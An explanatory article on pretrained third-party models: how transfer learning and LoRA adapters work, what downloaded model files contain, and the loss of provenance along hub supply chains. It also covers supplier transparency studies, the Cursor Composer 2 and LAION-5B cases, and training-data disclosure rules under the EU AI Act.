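# Pretrained models from third parties: hidden training histories, hosting platforms and explanations of transferred models

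## What does a user receive with a pretrained model from a third party?

A pretrained model is a machine learning model that somebody has already trained, usually on a large general dataset, and that other people then use or adapt. Most machine learning systems now begin with one. A clinic that wants software to sort X-rays, or a shop that wants a program to answer its email, usually adapts a model from a supplier, often a large technology company or a research group. Suppliers publish many of these models for download on Hugging Face, the best-known of the platforms called model hubs. Other models stay on the supplier's computers, and customers pay to send them questions over the internet.

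Either way, the user depends on training done elsewhere, usually on data the user has never seen. How much of the model the user can examine varies a good deal with the form in which it arrives.

### How transfer learning works

This kind of reuse is called transfer learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a violinist, who learns the piano faster than other people do because the two skills share some knowledge. They define a domain as a kind of input together with how often each input occurs, and a task as a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns them to inputs. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and task to get a better labelling function for a target domain and task. That knowledge may come as the source data or as a model trained on those data, but the user of a third-party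 model normally gets only the model.

In a neural network, this knowledge sits in the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. The network passes its input through a series of layers, and training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. Wu and He (2024), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, split such a network *f* into two parts. A feature extractor *g* turns the input into a list of numbers, and a prediction function *h*, usually called the head, turns that list into an answer, so that *f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)). In a network that recognises objects in images, the first layers detect edges and corners, and the last ones assemble these into whole objects (Janiesch, Zschech and Heinrich, 2021, *Machine learning and deep learning*). Edges and corners occur in X-rays as well as in holiday photographs, so a user can keep much of the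 extractor and replace the head.

People usually use a pretrained model because they have too little labelled data. Wu and He give the example of a farmer who wants to predict the nitrogen and chlorophyll content of sorghum from the light its leaves reflect. Labelled sorghum samples are slow and expensive to collect, but another farmer already has a dataset on maize. The other reason is cost. Janiesch and colleagues point out that transfer learning makes these systems accessible to small and medium-sized firms, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) lists lower costs and greater control among the motives for choosing openly released models.

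Transfer can also do harm. Spanish and French are close relatives, yet a Spanish speaker learning French may use the wrong word or conjugation precisely because of the resemblance. Zhuang and colleagues call the machine learning counterpart negative transfer. Wu and He sum up many theoretical results on when transfer works in a single inequality:

error on the target ≤ error on the source + distance between the two domains + remaining terms

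The remaining terms cover factors such as the number of training samples and the complexity of the model. Estimating the distance directly requires samples from both domains. A user who downloads a pretrained model has samples from only one, so they have to test the model on their own labelled examples instead.

### Three ways to adapt a model

The method that needs the least computation keeps the feature extractor unchanged and trains only a new head. It needs little data and works well when the existing features already suit the new task, but the extractor can't learn new features.

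Full fine-tuning is the other extreme. Fine-tuning trains a base model further on the user's own, usually smaller, dataset, and the full version can change every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported that full fine-tuning of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, and that each adapted version filled another 350 gigabytes of storage. Their paper, *LoRA*, proposed a method that needs less of both. The problem has grown as models have become larger, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) calls adjusting every weight "prohibitively expensive" at current sizes.

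The third method freezes the base model and trains a small set of additional weights, known as an adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common kind. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. Let *W*₀ be one of these matrices. LoRA leaves it untouched and learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*₀. For an input *x* the layer then computes

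*W*₀*x* + *BA**x*

(in practice with a constant factor on the second term). *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like its base at the first step of training.

*A* and *B* have few weights to train because they are thin. One of GPT-3's matrices is 12,288 by 12,288 and has about 151 million weights. With a rank of 4, *A* has 4 rows of 12,288 numbers and *B* has 4 columns of 12,288, which makes 98,304 weights to train, or 0.065% of the original. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, so they trained roughly 0.01% as many weights as the whole model has. The file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

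In their tests on RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million weights, LoRA trained 0.3 million weights and averaged 87.2 over eight language tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning score comes from earlier work by other researchers, so LoRA's small lead means little, but there was no sign of a large loss in quality. Five years later, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the method as still "commonly used".

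An adapter can be published as a separate small file, which makes it clear that the model was built on a base. Its maker can also add the adapter's update *BA* to the base weights *W*₀ and publish the sum. The merged file has the same size and shape as the base, and its weights alone don't show which training came later. A user who also has the base file can subtract it from the merged one to recover the update, but without it the user has to rely on the publisher to say which base was used.

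### Three forms of supply

A user who downloads the weights gets the most. They can read every number in the file, run the model offline as often as they like, trace how each layer responds to an input, and keep a copy that nobody else can alter. Such models are called "open-weight", but the term doesn't imply that the training data is available. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. A harder limit is that, while a patient reader can look up what an ordinary program does in a given case in its source code, a user may have all 27 billion numbers of a mid-sized model and still be unable to tell from them what it will do with an unusual input.

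With a hosted model, the weights stay with the provider. The customer sends text or images through an API, an interface by which one program calls another, and gets the output back. The customer can also see the documentation, the price and, in some services, the probabilities that the model assigned to alternative words. The customer cannot see any instructions that the provider places before the customer's text, any filters on the input or output, or any compression applied to save money. The provider can replace the model at any time and keep the same name. Hosting has one security advantage over a download, because no file from a stranger runs on the customer's machine, but the customer's data go to the provider's machines.

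Hosted fine-tuning lies between the two. The customer uploads examples, chooses a base model and a few settings, and receives an adapted model under a private name, which they usually query through the same kind of API. The customer knows exactly what is in their dataset and can monitor the error during training. The base weights generally remain hidden, and often so do the adapted weights and the details of the training run. LoRA suits this business well because, as Hu and colleagues describe, a provider can keep one copy of the base model in memory and swap small adapters in and out for different customers.

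A hosted service can offer models that are also available for download. Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, offers only open-weight base models (Hugging Face, 2026). A Tinker customer could therefore download the same base model from a hub and examine it, which someone fine-tuning a closed model cannot do.

### What is in a downloaded model

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, only some of which can run code on the user's computer.

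| Part | What it does | Can it carry instructions to a computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the learned numbers, often many gigabytes of them | Depends on the file format: some hold only data, while others, such as pickle, can run code when a program opens them |
| Configuration | Records the type of network, the number of layers and similar settings | Not alone, but it can direct the loading software to code in the package |
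| Tokenizer | Cuts text into fragments and gives each one a number | Normally no; it consists of a vocabulary and splitting rules |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the single text that the model reads | Yes, within limits: it is a small program, which loading software normally runs in a restricted environment |
| Code (optional) | Defines a network that standard software doesn't recognise | Yes, with the same powers as any other program the user runs |
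| Model card | Describes the data, training, intended use and limits | No, though readers may copy commands from it |

The chat template is easy to overlook. Every conversational language model needs one because the network reads a single stream of text, and the template inserts the markers that separate the user's words from the model's earlier answers. It can also insert sentences the user never typed, such as a standing instruction to answer in a certain manner. Whoever edits the template can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. The tokenizer matters too, because good weights produce nonsense with the wrong one. Checking only the weights file thus misses part of what determines the output.

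Some models come as a single file instead of a folder. GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, stores the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template together.

### From data collector to product

Several parties may have handled a model before it reaches the person who relies on it. One plausible chain runs:

data collector → supplier of the base model → fine-tuner → converter → hub → developer → deployed product

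Suppose a non-profit organisation gathers text from the web, and a company filters the text and trains a base model on it. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model for legal questions. A stranger to both of them then quantizes the result, storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a laptop. Hugging Face hosts the file. A software firm downloads it and builds it into a program for checking contracts, and a law office buys the program. The law office may know the name of the software firm but of no one earlier in the chain. If the software firm had rented the model through an API instead, the company running the servers would replace Hugging Face in the chain or be added to it.

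Many intermediaries operate between a model's original developer and its user. Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads on Hugging Face before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and the platform's spring report describes many of them as quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's base models. For example, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on the platform, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report that Hugging Face issued in August.

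That is a count of conversions, and most conversions may have few users, but some are downloaded more than the original. On Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek's own upload of a recent V4.1 Flash model had 117,000 downloads, while a GGUF conversion by a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria had 1.38 million. On the same page, however, the original Qwen3.8-27B had far more downloads than its altered versions.

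Nobody seems to have a firm count of how many models descend from a given base. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model whose uploader tagged it with the name. Alibaba's own figure in August was above 300,000, Fortune (2026) reported. Different definitions must explain part of the gap. Tags are also accurate only if uploaders remember what their models derive from and report it honestly.

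The same page counted 3,192,960 models in all. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the platform also holds a million datasets and 1.5 million small applications, and that users added about two million repositories (the folders that store the models, datasets and applications) in the first ten months of the year. In September, roughly one in seven new repositories came from software that identified itself as an AI agent, so the hobbyist in the chain above may be an AI agent. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, said the platform has more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies.

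Use is far more concentrated than supply. According to The AI Wire's summary, 85.6% of the models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. The most downloaded models are often old and small. Thirteen of the top 25 date from 2022, and none from 2026. One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a feature extractor in the sense above, turning sentences into lists of numbers for search engines and similar software. Users and their automated systems downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months. A fault in a model like that would affect a great many products whose makers have probably never thought of it as a supplier's work.

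The responsibilities of the parties in the chain to one another were unsettled in 2021, when Janiesch and colleagues wrote that guidelines for responsible transfer learning "have yet to be established". They were discussing online marketplaces, such as those of Microsoft and Amazon, where firms with little expertise of their own can buy pretrained models. The remark comes from a general introduction to machine learning and is not based on a survey of these services. They advised buyers to apply protocols about as strict as those for human operators who make similar decisions. They thought that reusing a publicly available model may not be an option where the stakes are high.

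## How much do suppliers reveal about training data and procedures?

Most suppliers of pretrained models disclose something about how they made them, but they omit the training data more often than anything else. A supplier can document one aspect of a model thoroughly and disclose nothing about another.

| Layer | What full disclosure would include | What a user could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Websites, books, licensed collections, customers' conversations and machine-written text, with the amount of each | Whether the supplier had a right to the data, and which languages, periods or patients they cover |
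| Filtering | The rules and code for removing duplicates, spam or adult material | What the filters threw away by mistake |
| Labelling | Who labelled or rated the examples, and under what instructions | Whether a label means what the user thinks it means |
| Training recipe | The stages of training, their settings and the code | Whether somebody else can repeat the training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from different points in training | When a behaviour first appeared |
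| Base model | The name and version of any model the supplier started from | Which licence terms and faults may have come with it |
| Evaluation | Test questions, scoring code, and the overlap between tests and training data | Whether the published scores mean much |

A supplier that describes its training data on a model card as "15 trillion tokens of public web text" (a token is a word or part of one) reveals how much data it used but almost nothing about what the data contain.

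### Open weights and open data

Few open-weight models come with their data and code, as Mozilla's comparison suggests. The best known that do are the Olmo language models from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released that generation's weights from every stage, the training data, the code for cleaning and mixing the data, logs of the training runs, and evaluation code with a tool for removing test questions from training text. In its *Olmo 3* announcement, extended in December 2025 to cover version 3.1, Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data".

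In March, Ai2 (2026) added Olmo Hybrid to the family. It matched Olmo 3 on a test of general knowledge after training on 49% fewer tokens. Outsiders can examine this comparison because they know what data both models were trained on. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents the newest members, five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

Suppose a user finds that a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. With any open-weight model, the user can measure how often this happens and examine the weights. With Olmo, they can also search the training text for the drug's name, check whether a filter removed the correct guidance, and load earlier checkpoints to see when the error appeared. In September, Ai2 described how the interpretability company Goodfire used Ai2's data for the later stages of training to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training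 examples and test targeted fixes.

Users who choose fully open models still give up some capability. The largest Olmo 3 models have 32 billion weights, while the biggest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Ai2 is working to narrow this gap, and *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software for models in the trillion-weight range. Other suppliers also publish details of their training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model with 16 billion weights, trained on AMD's chips. The model's makers published the code, the data mixtures and checkpoints from every major stage.

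### What the large companies disclose

The most careful measurement of company practice is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these indicators, 34 concern the data, computation and methods behind a company's flagship model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Seven companies filled in a report. For the other six, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and companies could then contest their scores.

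The 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100. On the 34 indicators about how the model was built, the average was 9.2 and the median 6. IBM earned all 34, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Five indicators covered the training data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether the description is good enough for someone to rebuild the dataset. Eight companies scored zero on all five.

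Whether a company publishes its weights turned out to be a poor predictor of how much else it discloses. Among the five companies with open-weight flagships, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, which is below the average for the whole group. That low score matters to many users because so many other models descend from Alibaba's Qwen. Disclosure also varies within companies. AI21 Labs scored 92% on how it acquires data but zero on what the data contain.

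The average in 2024 was 58. Some companies became more secretive over the next year. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the team also rewrote the test between the two editions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports, and Mistral, which lost 37 points, was among those that didn't. The low level in 2025 is therefore better established than the size of the fall.

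### Which fields of the model card stay empty

The index covers only large companies. Model cards are the main documentation for the millions of models on Hugging Face, and several teams have tallied what the cards include.

In October 2022 the platform had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, searched those cards by keyword for the standard sections and found a training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models included the last two more often, with limitations in 39% and evaluation in 47%.

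Only 32.7% of the training sections discussed the training data, and more discussed technical settings such as the number of examples per training step. Multiplying that figure by the share of cards with a training section suggests that about a quarter of all cards described the data. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) later counted by hand and found a similar share. Nearly 68% of the models had no information about training data, about 85% had none about the training process, and 74% had none about evaluation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 378 cards and found a heading for training data in 57.7%, but it put the share with nothing under the heading at 30.2%.

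Unlike the other counts, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards. The difference probably comes from which cards each team picked and how little text it accepted as documentation. Even in that sample, the cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations but rarely discussed them in depth.

Lack of time explains some of the gaps. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that the team did not change. But an outsider can write down only what is already public, and can't recover where the data came from if the supplier never recorded it.

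### What engineers do without the information

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, recruited from among the platform's most prolific contributors, about how they choose models. The engineers first decided whether an existing model could do the job, then picked an architecture and a particular model, then fine-tuned and compared a few candidates on their own task, and then deployed one.

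Ten of the 12 people complained of missing details, including those about datasets, licences and robustness. Nine had found that a model's real accuracy or speed differed from the supplier's claim. Two couldn't reproduce a supplier's results even after following its steps with the same model, data and hardware. Four wanted to know more about the datasets because, as one put it, "different authors process data differently". Two wanted training logs to see how the supplier had produced the model. Only three brought up malicious models or privacy.

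Without this information, most of them looked at popularity and took a high download count as a sign that other people trusted the model. They also favoured models from large companies such as Google and Meta because they believed "the datasets are carefully cleaned". Both habits are understandable, but they provide no information about the data. SpanBERT, a language model, had 6.9 million downloads a month at the time but no model card.

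All of the engineers interviewed could test a model on their own task, but they still had questions that only the supplier could answer. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each problem is.

### Lineage and licences across the hub

Information also gets lost as models pass from one developer to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each model to the parent its uploader named. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations.

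By then 67% of models had a card, and almost every model with known relatives had one. Within families, though, the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's. About 30% of derived models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which fine-tuning software inserts. The model at the end of the chain therefore tends to have the shortest card, although it has the longest history. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of the platform's downloads to models at least two steps removed from their original.

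Licences can also change between a parent model and the models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues could compare licences in 320,065 parent-child pairs. The licences differed in 15% of them, and most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. In derived models, it was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 and MIT, which contain no such conditions. A firm that reads only the derived model's licence may believe it is allowed to do something that the base model's supplier has prohibited.

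These records depend on uploaders' own tags, so the study can't reveal how many undeclared descendants there are.

### A product with an undisclosed base

Commercial products have the same gap. In the 2025 transparency index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their flagship depended on.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming assistant, launched a model named Composer 2 and presented it as its own achievement. It did not mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found out within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. He routed the traffic between the Cursor program and its servers through his own program and saw the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning,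 a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. If its engineers had not overlooked this at launch, customers might not have learned about the base model for a long time.

Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder said that leaving it out had been a mistake. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the total computation went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Customers can't work out from that figure how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Kimi. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3 against its predecessor's 44.2, and a reader who didn't know about the base model would have credited the whole improvement to Cursor's training.

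In a public reply that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described its use of Kimi as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" through a hosting company. VentureBeat still thought that Cursor may not have met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence at first, and Moonshot did not address this in its reply.

Cursor has since disclosed more. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training, first on more text and then by reinforcement learning, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. For the next version, Composer 2.5, the base model was public, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

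### LAION-5B

The other case is a dataset that anyone could inspect. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.85 billion web addresses of images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel took the entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe and compared digital fingerprints of those images with databases of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. He thought the count was too low, partly because many links no longer worked.

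LAION distributed links, and each developer downloaded the images itself, at a different time and with different filters. A model card that names LAION-5B therefore doesn't show whether the model was trained on the illegal images. Once the links were dead, only developers that had kept their downloads or a precise record of them could establish whether their training data were lawful, and keeping the downloads might mean possessing illegal material.

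LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. This helped people who had yet to train a model, but removing links from a dataset does not change the weights of models already trained on it. Thiel had urged suppliers to withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, also in August 2024, but by then other people had copied and adapted it many times.

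Thiel could do this work because LAION had published the list. If a company gathers images from the same web and keeps its list private, the list may include the same material without any outsider knowing. Publishing a sample would not have been enough either. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any.

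### What nobody can calculate without the data

Test contamination is the plainest example. If a model saw some of the test questions during training, its score partly measures memory. Let *c* be the share of questions it had seen, *m* its accuracy on those and *u* its accuracy on questions that were new to it. Then

score = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

A buyer wants to know how accurately a model answers test questions that were not in its training data. Suppose it scores 80% overall and gets 95% of the questions it has seen right. If it had seen none of the test, its accuracy on unseen questions is 80%. If it had seen 30% of the test, that accuracy is about 74%, and if it had seen 60%, about 58%. Anyone with the training data can sort the questions into seen and unseen and score each group, although reworded questions are harder to catch. Without the data, the buyer can't tell which of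 these cases applies. Statistical tests on the model alone can sometimes suggest that it saw test questions, but they don't measure what share it saw.

A hospital that adapts a model for reading X-rays may want to know how many children, or how many people with a rare lung disease, were in the training set. It can't work this out from the model's weights. It can test the model on its own patients, which is more useful if there are enough of them, but for a rare disease there may be only 40. If the model gets 36 right, the accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. The hospital still doesn't know whether the supplier's data included ten such patients or ten thousand. It also can't rule out that some of its 40 patients were in the training set, since it may once have contributed images to a public collection.

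The same goes for a photographer who wants to know whether a supplier used her pictures, or a clinic that buys two models so that one can check the other. If both models were trained on the same mislabelled scans, they may well make the same mistakes.

### Why suppliers withhold data

Of the reasons suppliers have for keeping training data secret, copyright involves the most money. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits against developers discourage openness about training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them. A detailed list of sources would make further claims much easier to bring, so companies have a sensible reason not to publish one. For everyone else, copyright is closer to a reason for disclosure, because rights holders can't enforce their rights without knowing that someone has used their work. Laws in the European Union and elsewhere have begun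 to require some of this information. Companies also keep quiet about data they have paid for. Only IBM named the licensed sources in its training data, although the press had reported widely on such deals.

Companies also compete on data. Choosing, cleaning and mixing it takes a great deal of work, and a rival that knew how it was done could skip most of that work. Wan and colleagues reply that all these companies face similar pressures, yet their scores on the upstream indicators range from zero to 34, so the companies' own choices must explain much of the difference. That is a fair point, but IBM sells to businesses that ask about provenance, and the model it disclosed is a modest one, so it may have had more to gain and less to lose than OpenAI. IBM's example shows that a large company can disclose all this and stay in business, but disclosure might still do serious harm to a company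 whose main asset is having the best model.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish certain data. Nobody should put patients' records or customers' conversations online so that others can audit a model, and people could have used LAION's list to find illegal images. But privacy is a much weaker reason for refusing to describe the data or to let an auditor examine them under confidentiality.

The security argument for secrecy also has some merit. Someone who knows exactly which websites a supplier collects text from can try to plant text there before the next collection. But secrecy may not help much when an attacker can guess the largest sources. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both described how they protect their weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point for it.

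None of these reasons explains everything that suppliers leave out. For example, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed what percentage of test questions appear in its own training data. A supplier could count these questions and publish only the percentage without exposing anyone's records or any real trade secret, and the figure would be of little help to a claimant in a copyright case.

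## What does the law require suppliers to disclose?

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 are the best-known laws that require suppliers to publish information about their training data. These disclosures help when a model card is empty, but they rarely contain enough detail for a user to judge whether a model suits a particular job.

### Three sets of documents under the AI Act

The Act's rules for model suppliers, which it calls providers, apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Many popular models fall outside that definition, including the feature extractor all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which only turns sentences into numbers.

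Article 53 of the Act requires suppliers to prepare three sets of documents, each for a different audience. Regulators can request technical documentation describing the network, the training process, the origin and selection of the data, and the computation and energy used. Companies that build the model into their own products get a shorter set covering the model's abilities, limits, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its data. Suppliers may withhold trade secrets from this set. The public gets a summary of the training content. Suppliers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

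Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the first two sets if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free licence. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption doesn't cover the public summary, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains. A firm that downloads an open-source model can therefore inspect the weights, but Article 53 gives it no right to the documentation that a closed model's customers receive.

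### What the public summary contains

Suppliers have to follow an official template, which covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning. How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

| Source of data | What the supplier must state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, meaning more than 3% of all the public data of its type; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets, and the size of each |
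| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether such deals exist, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | The other party and the content |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Web pages the supplier collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and works, and the other 90% of domains |
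| Users' data | Whether it was used, and from which of the supplier's services | How much, and from whom |
| Text or images made by AI | Name of the model that made them, if it is on the EU market; some information about it otherwise | The amount |

Suppliers report the size of their text data only roughly, by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a 10,000-fold range. A model card with only "15 trillion tokens of public web text" is more precise about size than the law requires. Suppliers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, or how many test questions were in the training data.

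The 3% rule also lets suppliers leave out details of their training data. A supplier that trained on 50 public datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would make up only 2% of the total. Even if a supplier relied heavily on LAION-5B and had to name it, it would not have to say which of the images it had downloaded.

The list of domains is the most specific part. Under the 10% rule, a company that collected pages from ten million domains would list a million of them. Small and medium-sized companies can limit the list to 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the rule's scope. A photographer whose small website is not on the list still wouldn't know whether the company had used her pictures. The Commission recommends that suppliers answer such questions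 on request, but they don't have to. The hospital that wants to know how many children were in the data may not find out either, because the template calls for demographic details only where they are relevant, readily available and practicable to report.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a supplier

Anyone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats this threshold as a rule of thumb for the real test, which is whether the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

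A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A base model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. A law firm that fully fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

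Fine-tuners often don't know how much computation went into the base model. In that case, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the base model has systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the law firm, that would lower the limit to about 700 billion tokens, still 7,000 times the size of its dataset.

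Cursor's Composer 2 exceeds the threshold. If a quarter of the total computation went into Kimi K2.5 and the rest into Cursor's own training, Cursor used three times the computation that went into the base model, or nine times the threshold. A provider in that position has to name the base model in a field called "model dependencies" and summarise the data it added. It doesn't have to describe the base model's training data, which is left to the base model's own summary.

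The threshold exempts hobbyists from a duty that most of them could not meet. But nearly everyone who fine-tunes, merges or converts models on a hub falls below it, so the law does little about the loss of information along the chain.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and public summaries for new general-purpose models |
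| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Public summaries for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, according to the National Law Review, but did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models.

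The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. The Commission can also restrict access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office checks whether a supplier has filled in the template properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data, so a false but complete summary could pass unless someone had a reason to investigate.

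The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for companies that build on someone else's model to report problems. The same week, the Commission told the news site Euractiv that it had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The recipients included developers that had not published the training data form, according to the site's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores such a request gets another one and then risks a fine.

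In a November letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of penalties. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what suppliers declare about themselves, and called for the means to verify those declarations.

### The summaries published so far

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller suppliers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary.

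They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the supplier gave its name and whether a description was clear, and scored each one as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. They judged transparency by whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness by whether people could find and understand it.

| Model | Supplier | Transparency | Usefulness |
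|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it follows laws on personal information, and it left out the section on users' data. The other four documents are evidence that small organisations can complete the form, so the effort is a poor excuse for companies with thousands of employees.

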